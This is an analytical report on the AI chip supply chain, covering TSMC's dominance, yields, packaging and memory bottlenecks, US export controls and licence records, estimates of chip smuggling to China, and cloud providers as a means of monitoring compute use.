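In its recent work on supply constraints, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC accounts for approximately 90% of advanced fabrication. It divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, then uses the assumed share to scale the result up to world supply. If TSMC's true share were 80%, world supply would be 12.5% larger than Epoch AI calculates. The results therefore can't independently confirm the 90% figure.

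TSMC's share of AI chip production is probably higher than any of the market-wide figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the advanced wafers in AI chips entirely through TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre families of processes. In the third quarter of 2026, these two families brought in 61% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and all processes at 7 nanometres and below brought in 79%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*.

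TSMC's share and Taiwan's are also starting to diverge. The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030* reported in May 2026 that TSMC's first fab in Arizona was in production, and that the company expected output there to grow 1.8-fold in 2026. Taiwan had 71% of advanced capacity in 2021, according to TrendForce data in I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*, and SemiMedia cites a TrendForce forecast of about 55% by 2030. Varadarajan and colleagues expect the United States to have 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032. Such forecasts depend on companies' plans, and theirs counted on a fab in Magdeburg, Germany, that Intel cancelled in 2025.

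TSMC owns the new fabs in Arizona, so they do little to reduce the risk that it will refuse a customer's order. They do give the US government more direct legal power over part of TSMC's output.

### Replacing TSMC

Few companies have tried to compete at the leading edge. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) lists only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to make logic chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale. Two other large contract manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to make them.

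TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first wasn't expected until the third. These were Samsung's and Intel's own processors, so they show that the two firms can make such chips, but not that either could take on Nvidia's orders at a yield and price similar to TSMC's. TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter, according to TrendForce, yet Samsung lost market share. This suggests that customers don't regard Samsung as a close substitute, since the shortage at TSMC would otherwise probably have sent more of them there.

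Moving a chip design to another manufacturer can also take a year or more. Each manufacturer has its own rules for laying out circuits, so engineers must redo much of the physical design.

BCG and SIA estimate that a one-year halt in Taiwan's contract chip manufacturing would cost its manufacturers $42 billion in revenue and the makers of electronic devices $490 billion. They also estimate that replacing all of that capacity, including older processes, would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years looks optimistic for the most advanced chips. Varadarajan and colleagues say that some fabs take more than five years to bring online, and TSMC, despite its experience, took about four years to reach volume production in Arizona after announcing the project in 2020. Cost is another obstacle. In 2021, building a fab in the United States and running it for ten years cost 25–50% more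 than in Asia, and BCG and SIA attribute 40–70% of the difference to government incentives.

### How defects limit output

A fab's capacity in wafers is a poor guide to how many AI chips it can sell, because every wafer has defects and large chips are especially likely to catch one. The piece of silicon in Nvidia's H100, called a die, has an area of 814 mm². A standard wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm², so 87 dies would fit if none of it went to waste. Rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circle, however. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A is

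N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

which gives about 63 dies.

If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−AD). Here A is 8.14 cm². At D = 0.1 the chance is e^(−0.814), or 44%, so about 28 of the 63 dies are flawless. At D = 0.3 it is e^(−2.442), or 8.7%, so between five and six are flawless, about a fifth as many.

Designers can make some defective dies usable by including spare parts. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, but the version for large servers uses at most 132, so a few faulty blocks don't ruin it. If a manufacturer could sell every die with no more than one defect, the usable fraction would be e^(−AD) × (1 + AD). That gives about 51 dies per wafer at the lower defect density and 19 at the higher one. In practice, a single defect can still ruin a die if it falls in a part with no spare, though some designs can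 tolerate several defects in other parts.

Another remedy is to make each chip from two half-size dies joined together. About 140 half-size dies fit on a wafer. At the higher defect density, 41 of them are flawless, enough for 20 pairs, compared with five or six flawless full-size dies. A fab with a poor process can recover much of its lost output this way, provided someone can connect the halves well enough to work as one chip.

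These defect densities are illustrative because fabs keep the real ones secret. Outsiders estimating output therefore have to assume a density, and a modest error in it can change their estimate severalfold.

### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging connects dies. An AI chip needs its logic die very close to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data it is working on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that TSMC's method, CoWoS, puts the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Conventional packaging can't make enough connections in so small a space.

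Epoch AI describes a reliance on TSMC for packaging leading AI chips, so the company that makes most of the logic dies also joins them to their memory. National packaging statistics don't show this reliance. Varadarajan and colleagues find that mainland China and Taiwan together have nearly 60% of the world's capacity for assembly, testing and packaging, but conventional packaging makes up $51 billion of that $95 billion market, so China's large share of the total doesn't mean it can package a leading AI chip.

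Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then expanded quickly, and it forecasts that CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold in total. Zeng reports a target of 125,000 wafers a month. The shortage eased even though packaging remained as concentrated as before, which makes packaging a weaker long-term constraint than lithography, at least for customers TSMC is willing to serve. A company it won't serve would first have to develop a comparable process. American capacity is also still some way off, since TSMC did not expect to begin work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona until 2026.

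Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the logic die's share stayed at about 13–14%. Total component spending rose from roughly $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. They also dominate the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM. According to TrendForce figures in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. The ranking can differ for HBM alone, where SK hynix led in 2025.

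Having three suppliers instead of one helps a buyer that loses one of them only if the other two have spare capacity, and in 2026 they had little. DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in one quarter, mostly because of higher prices. North American cloud companies had negotiated multiyear contracts, and price caps in such contracts covered nearly half of all purchases. Smaller buyers without these contracts had to pay market prices. The three producers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but this reduces the memory supply for phones and computers, and new fabs take years to build.

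How soon a supply cutoff would reduce AI chip shipments depends on the stage of production it affected. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. Without stockpiles, losing wafers would start to reduce shipments after roughly four months, and losing packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would do so after roughly two.

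### Nvidia and other chip designers

Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%, citing work by the British competition authority from 2021 and a Reuters report from 2023. The figure excludes AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it isn't Nvidia's share of all AI chips, though people often read it that way.

Nvidia accounted for a little over 60% of the computing power of AI chips sold around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, which include the main alternatives. Nvidia is still by far the largest designer on this measure, but the rest of the market is four times as large as the older figure suggests. Neither percentage measures what an ordinary buyer can get, because Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves and mostly rent out the others through their own cloud services.

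BCG and SIA report another figure above 90%, the combined share of American companies in advanced processors. It includes ordinary personal computer processors and doesn't measure Nvidia's own share.

Designing a new AI chip is much faster than developing a new lithography machine. Google had its first TPU in its data centres about 15 months after starting the project. Customers may find it harder to switch from Nvidia's chips, because many have built their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt it. A company with hundreds of engineers can adapt its software more easily than a university group can.

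AMD, Google and Amazon offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but all four designers depend on the same suppliers for TSMC's advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer that Nvidia turned away could go to AMD, but if TSMC stopped production, all four designers would soon run out of chips. Even switching from Nvidia to Google by choice takes time when TSMC is fully booked, because Google can expand quickly only if another company gives up capacity. Competition between designers therefore protects buyers against Nvidia's decisions, but hardly protects them against a shortage or embargo further up the supply chain.

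### Equipment controls and Chinese production

Governments have used chipmaking equipment more than any other part of chip production to restrict China. In 2019 the Dutch government let a licence for an EUV sale to China lapse. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended licensing to ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September.

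The three governments needed one another because American companies account for only 47% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, Japanese companies for 26%, and European companies for 18%, according to Varadarajan and colleagues.

Controls on new sales left China with the DUV machines it already had. The Hoover Institution describes a cryptocurrency-mining chip from SMIC that outside analysts said had some features of a process below 10 nanometres. In 2023, a 7-nanometre SMIC processor appeared in a Huawei phone. Varadarajan and colleagues show no Chinese capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022, but their data exclude research fabs and those that process fewer than 5,000 wafers a month, so their figure is compatible with the reports of SMIC's chips. They expect China to have 2–3% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2032, and 19% of capacity at 10–22 nanometres, up from 6% in 2022.

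SMIC's revenue doesn't show how many AI chips it makes. Revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion, but TrendForce attributes the growth to consumer electronics, memory shortages, networking products and the smaller chips that surround AI processors.

Estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, are more direct, but those for 2025 that You, Somala and Edelman compared range from 200,000 to about 800,000. Uncertainty about yield makes it hard to choose between them. Making 800,000 dies a year the size of the H100's would take about 2,400 wafers a month at the lower defect density and 12,000 at the higher one. A line processing 6,000 wafers a month could make two million such dies a year or only 400,000, so an analyst who knew exactly how many machines SMIC had could still be wrong about its output by a factor of five. Huawei's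 dies are smaller, but its Ascend 910C contains two of them, and the company also needs SMIC's advanced capacity for phone chips.

Both estimates could be right if the lower one, from the US Commerce Department, covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. In that case, about three-quarters of Huawei's chips would contain foreign components. The obvious candidates are dies from TSMC and foreign HBM. TSMC had made Ascend dies for another company, which it stopped supplying in 2024, and Huawei could buy foreign HBM until the United States restricted exports to China that December. Output that relied on stocks of either would fall as they ran out, unless domestic suppliers provided replacements.

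China has a substantial memory industry. The three leaders and the Taiwanese firms that UDN lists account for all but about 10% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the remainder, some $19 billion, probably belongs to CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, though this is inferred by subtraction. The estimate also concerns ordinary DRAM. HBM additionally requires stacking many dies and connecting them vertically, and one bad die or connection can ruin the stack.

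On this evidence, HBM supply appears to limit Chinese AI chip production more than processor manufacturing does in the short run. SMIC has made 7-nanometre processors since at least 2023 and can partly make up for poor yields by processing more wafers. Chinese firms have a much shorter record, if any, of making HBM. The evidence is indirect, and the conclusion would weaken if Huawei's stockpile proved larger than expected or CXMT began supplying HBM in quantity.

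Lithography is likely to matter more over the longer term. China accounts for 20% of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, so its toolmakers have a large home market. But SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography firm, had developed only demonstration equipment when Varadarajan and colleagues wrote. Until China has better lithography machines, SMIC must keep using repeated DUV exposures for its most advanced chips, which adds cost and defects.

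## Export licences and diversion of finished chips

Huawei's output is limited, so Chinese AI developers have a strong incentive to buy finished chips from abroad. The US government decides which chips American companies may sell them, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. BIS rules cover goods shipped from America and foreign products made with American technology, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

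### How a chip comes to need a licence

An exporter first calculates the chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It handles 16-bit numbers at half that speed, which gives the same TPP, so a designer can't lower the figure by quoting a different number format.

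The rules also depend on where the chip is going and who is buying it. They are strictest for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China, Russia and Iran. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, even if the chips are for a data centre elsewhere.

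If a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials presume they will refuse the application. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application without that presumption. The government can therefore open a market by changing the review policy without removing the licence requirement, as it did for some chips in January 2026.

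### Performance thresholds since 2022

The US began tightening controls on chips for China in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, but the first general limits on AI chips came in October 2022. They covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

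Nvidia's A100 met both criteria for requiring a licence. The company began selling Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which did not need a licence because their connections to other chips were slower, but which ran AI calculations at much the same speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one based on performance per unit of chip area, which brought both variants under the licence requirement. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory access, which often matters more than calculation speed when running a trained model.

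In April 2025 the government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences for certain chips bound for China, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports from the companies' stock-market filings. Nvidia's H20 was one of them. The TPP values below are calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed for China since |
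|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Its launch |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Its launch |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Its launch |

That August the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Former officials interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) doubted that this was legal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. A BIS official also noted that the licences didn't list the payment as a condition, so the licences alone don't show the full agreement.

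### Country tiers and chip caps

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could obtain chips almost freely. Licence applications for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Roughly 150 other countries, among them India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil, each got a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s.

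The cap did not depend on population. It would have allowed one H100 for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. It was also fixed in TPP, so countries could have bought fewer chips as chips became faster. A country that bought only B200s would have been limited to about 22,000.

A capped country could still have ended up with many more chips than its standard cap. A buyer could have ordered about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the country's allowance, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could have doubled its cap. Companies could also have applied to become "validated end users". According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, "universal" status was for companies headquartered in the allied countries, and "national" status was for companies headquartered anywhere else except Macau and the embargoed group. Universal status would have let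 a company build data centres in most of the world, with no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one capped country. National status would have let a company bring roughly 320,000 H100s into a capped country by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's own cap.

These terms would have favoured large, vetted operators over ordinary local buyers. A university or start-up in a capped country might have been near plenty of advanced chips, but they would have been in an American cloud company's data centre. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights.

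The Diffusion Rule is unusually good evidence that the US government intended to give countries different levels of access to chips, because the rule put the quotas in writing. It doesn't show what the quotas would have done, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### Chinese companies outside China

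For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement into the same section of the regulations as its new worldwide requirement. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters began asking whether it still enforced the older one, which applied to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that it did.

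By then exporters had had almost a year to act on the opposite assumption. According to *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody knows how many chips went to Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia during that time. One industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands. The source reportedly knew the supply chain well, but one anonymous person's figure, given without a method, is weak evidence.

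The legal doubt makes diversion harder to count. The bureau holds that these exports needed licences all along, but an exporter who read the 2025 announcement differently would have recorded them as ordinary sales. The guidance also allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice. Researchers could therefore disagree about how many servers had been diverted even if they agreed on where each one was and who owned it.

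Another rule, effective 19 November 2026, requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for giving the US government 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the licensing policy of 13 January as following from that announcement. The government introduced a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips at the same time. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the tariff may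 let the government collect its share without breaking the ban on licence fees, since most Nvidia chips are made abroad and would owe the tariff on entering the United States.

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. On performance alone, every chip in the table above except the B200 would qualify, though the MI325X only narrowly. The new TPP limit is more than four times the threshold set in 2022.

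Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for this case-by-case review. A Chinese company could therefore be allowed to receive H200s in Shanghai, while an application to send the same chips to its data centre in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial. The policy makes some sense as a way to collect the tariff and test the chips in the United States, but it is harder to explain as a way to keep compute out of China.

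The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The preamble states this limit in units of the product, but the binding text uses combined TPP, totalled from the chip's first commercial sales in America to the date of the application. The two methods give the same result for identical chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

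Because the count goes back to the chip's launch, an older chip can have a large allowance even if Americans have stopped buying it. The 50% limit also applies to each chip model separately, so it doesn't keep China's total compute at half of America's. American companies can also buy B200s and Google's TPUs, and Chinese companies have Huawei's chips and whatever they obtain without a licence.

Applicants must also certify that the exports won't delay any American order for their advanced chips, and that production for China won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. TSMC's most advanced lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, so this would have been easiest to show for chips already in stock.

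Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment in that country. The laboratory may test a sample rather than every chip, and it confirms the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. It must have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The test is good evidence of what the chips can do, but it doesn't show who will use them.

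The rule relies on customer checks. The exporter must describe the buyer's security and its procedures for screening remote users, and must list any intended remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Military and military-intelligence users may not receive the chips or access them remotely. Much of this information has to come from the buyer, who has the most reason to leave something out. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to check relevant certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

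### What the licence records count

Licence applications are normally confidential. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* explains that the responsible committees of Congress can request them, but the details stay secret unless the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The public therefore sees individual licences only when politicians release them, and only for the period those politicians select.

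The House Foreign Affairs Committee released AI chip licence documents on 19 November 2026. Its accompanying press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 3,444,160 and 879,868. It also reports that the figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 and that the approvals covered 21 applications for H200s and MI325Xs. It is a weak source, an automated report by a local news site, but Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* has the same figure for approvals, taken from the Financial Times.

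Approvals amounted to 26% of requests. Some of the other 74% may still have been pending in May, so BIS did not necessarily refuse them all.

The total requested is also a doubtful measure of demand. A company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Two suppliers may have been competing for the same order, in which case the total counts it twice. Under the 50% limit, shipping all 3.44 million chips would have required American sales of at least 6.9 million H200s and MI325Xs. That is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute in May 2026, so the requests probably exceeded what the rule could have allowed.

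Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that Nvidia received approval for 75,000 chips for Alibaba and about the same number each for ByteDance and Tencent. AMD received approval for about 75,000 for a ByteDance subsidiary, a similar number for a Tencent subsidiary and 75,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. The similar figures suggest that officials applied a standard ceiling to each pairing of supplier and customer. If they did, the 26% depends largely on how far each request exceeded the ceiling, and is weak evidence of how strictly officials judged each buyer.

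Few of these chips seem to have reached China. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The records from May mark the approved licences as not shipped. By July there had been "very few" shipments, according to the official in charge of BIS, quoted in South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which implies that it had shipped some. None of these sources gives a number for the shipments.

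Counting approved chips as delivered would badly distort an estimate of China's compute. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips come to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. You et al.'s central estimate for Huawei's entire 2025 output is 530,000.

Even a complete record of shipments would not show how many chips are in use. A delivered chip may sit in a warehouse until a building or power connection is ready, or its owner may sell it. Counting installed chips would require inspections of data centres or reliable reports from their operators, which licence files do not contain.

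In 2021, the same committee released records of 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC. BIS made a related argument then, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, that approved licences alone don't give "meaningful insight into the exports going to these two companies". BIS had an interest in playing down the licences, but it was right that a licence only permits a sale.

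The committee stressed the most alarming entries. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list doesn't itself prohibit chip sales, and the H200 rule defines military users separately. The committee also says that Nvidia's applications named "possible chip-smuggling fronts". According to Arab News, its chairman told the hearing that two of the companies were fake. These are a politician's allegations, not court findings. If they are correct, the customer checks failed at the approval stage, but the records don't show that either company received a chip.

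TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* attributes the low number of shipments to conflicting demands from Washington and Beijing. US rules required buyers to have security procedures and Nvidia to have sufficient stock in the United States, while the Chinese authorities set their own conditions. Because Beijing also imposed conditions, and Washington had approved the licensed chips, at least on paper, the whole shortfall should not be attributed to US controls.

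The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and would allow Congress to block them. The committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January.

### How researchers estimate diversion

Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a user or country that export rules bar from receiving them. Nobody keeps a register of diverted chips, so every total is inferred from the cases that someone noticed.

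The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2025 they estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports and other public evidence of the trade. The range is so wide mainly because getting from known deals to a total requires assumptions about two numbers that can't be observed: how many deals went undiscovered and how often different reports describe the same deal.

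People often quote the median alone, although it is 14 times the lower end of the range. The difference matters for policy because smuggling could be anything from a minor source of advanced chips for China to one of its main sources. Smuggling 10,000 H100s would add about 2% to the central estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, while 140,000 would add 26% and 300,000 more than half.

Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25. If the whole gap consisted of servers with eight AI chips each, it would represent about 85,000 chips at $300,000 a server, or 64,000 at $400,000. Both numbers are too high if some of the servers had no AI chips or if part of the gap comes only from differences in record-keeping. But the comparison covers one pair of countries and can detect only goods that at least one of them recorded,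 so the total across all routes could be much larger.

Court filings are far more specific. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network they accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 4,300 chips. Filings are the best evidence that a particular shipment existed, because they can draw on invoices, messages and seized goods, and defendants can contest them. But charges remain allegations until a conviction or guilty plea, and attempted exports may never have arrived.

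Adding up court cases would give a minimum estimate of smuggling, but that estimate would depend on how hard investigators look. In February 2026, the Commerce Department official who testified about the H200 said the government was stepping up its efforts against smuggling, so a later rise in prosecutions could reflect either more smuggling or more enforcement.

| Evidence | Period | Approximate number of chips |
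|---|---|---|
| US court case against one network | October 2024–May 2025 | 4,300, at an assumed price |
| Gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records | 2024–25 | 64,000–85,000, at assumed prices |
| CNAS estimate of smuggling into China | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| One industry source on exports to Chinese companies outside China | About a year to May 2026 | Hundreds of thousands |

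These rows can't be added together, because the same chips could appear in a court case, in the trade gap and in the CNAS total, and because the last row concerns chips that may never have entered China and that some exporters considered legal. The first three rows are compatible with one another mainly because the CNAS range is so wide.

A random audit would narrow the range. Suppose inspectors chose 400 chips at random from the records of exports to a region and could not find 20 of them. The estimated share of missing chips would be 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. BIS carries out end-use checks, and according to Mondaq, a law requires it to report those involving certain listed companies to Congress each year. But if officials choose sites that look suspicious, the failure rate will be higher than for exports in general, and nobody can use it to estimate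 a national total.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data-centre company that has bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The US Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

Sales records can show how many chips such a company bought. To find out whether any are missing, inspectors have to count the chips in its data centres and compare the total with those records. A company with every chip in place could still have broken the headquarters rule if its ultimate parent were Chinese, and investigators would need ownership records to establish that. It could also have rented the chips to Chinese customers over the internet, which US export rules generally allowed when the investigation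 began. Investigators would need the company's customer records to determine how much of its compute was used this way.

A large purchase by a company under suspicion is consistent with smuggling, unlicensed sales to a Chinese-owned firm or a lawful rental business. Investigators were trying to find out whether Megaspeed's chips had been diverted, so an estimate that counted all of them as diverted would assume the answer.

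## Cloud providers as a point of control

Nvidia could no longer control the chips it had sold to Megaspeed, but a cloud provider keeps its chips and sells time on them. It can cut off a customer at any moment, and its billing records already show how much compute each customer has used. Several researchers have therefore proposed using cloud providers to monitor and restrict access to compute.

### What a provider knows about its customers

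Cloud providers normally record the name and address a customer gave, the payment details, the number and type of chips rented, and the hours of use. Providers also have to monitor their machines, so they can measure how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them or in and out of the data centre.

A cloud provider doesn't normally know what its customers are using its computers for. Contracts usually keep its staff from looking at customers' code and data. Customers can encrypt what they store and send, and some recent AI chips can hide data from the provider even while processing it.

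A cloud provider can often tell from network traffic whether a customer is training a model or using it for inference. When a customer trains a large model, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly for weeks, but relatively little data enters or leaves the data centre. A chatbot service has steady traffic with the outside world, and its chips work in smaller groups. However, a model that designs toxins could produce the same traffic as one that designs medicines.

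A provider may also be unsure who its customer is, since the account may belong to a reseller or to a shell company with an unknown owner. What a provider knows also depends on how much of the system it runs. A company that rents out a building and electricity to a tenant with its own servers may know little more than how much power the tenant uses.

### Four roles and a know-your-customer scheme

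Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). As securers, providers protect AI models and infrastructure from theft and attack. As record keepers, they store information about customers and their compute use, which gives policymakers a better view of AI development. As verifiers, they check customers' activities, for example whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As enforcers, they act against customers who break the rules, for instance by limiting or ending their service.

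The paper argues that providers already have most of the information needed to work out how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference. Verifying anything more specific would probably require new technical tools or access to confidential data. Enforcement also creates a conflict of interest, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and sell AI models of their own. A provider that can suspend customers could use that power against a competitor, or overlook violations by a customer that pays it billions.

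*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme based mainly on record-keeping. It would give cloud providers duties similar to those of banks, which must establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The duties would cover customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model. The government would set this threshold with the industry's help and revise it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers.

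They see this as more precise than export controls. A government could limit how much compute a customer rents instead of banning a type of chip outright. If it later became worried about the customer, it could have the provider suspend access.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers. ChinaTalk's April 2026 newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government still needed something similar to find out how Chinese companies were using American chips.

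### Estimating a customer's training compute

A provider can estimate how much training a customer has done from four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak speed, and 40% is a reasonable guess for utilisation, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

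The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. This customer's cluster would pass that threshold after 29 days. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach after about 290 days.

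The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly but may have to guess the utilisation. At 20% the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 60% it would be 4.7 × 10²⁵. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, the central estimate would double. None of this changes the conclusion about the European threshold in this example, but it could for a customer closer to the threshold.

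A larger uncertainty is whether the customer used all the compute to train one model. The legal thresholds apply to each model separately, but a customer could use 10,000 chips for dozens of experiments or to answer users' questions. The formula therefore gives the maximum compute that any single model could have received.

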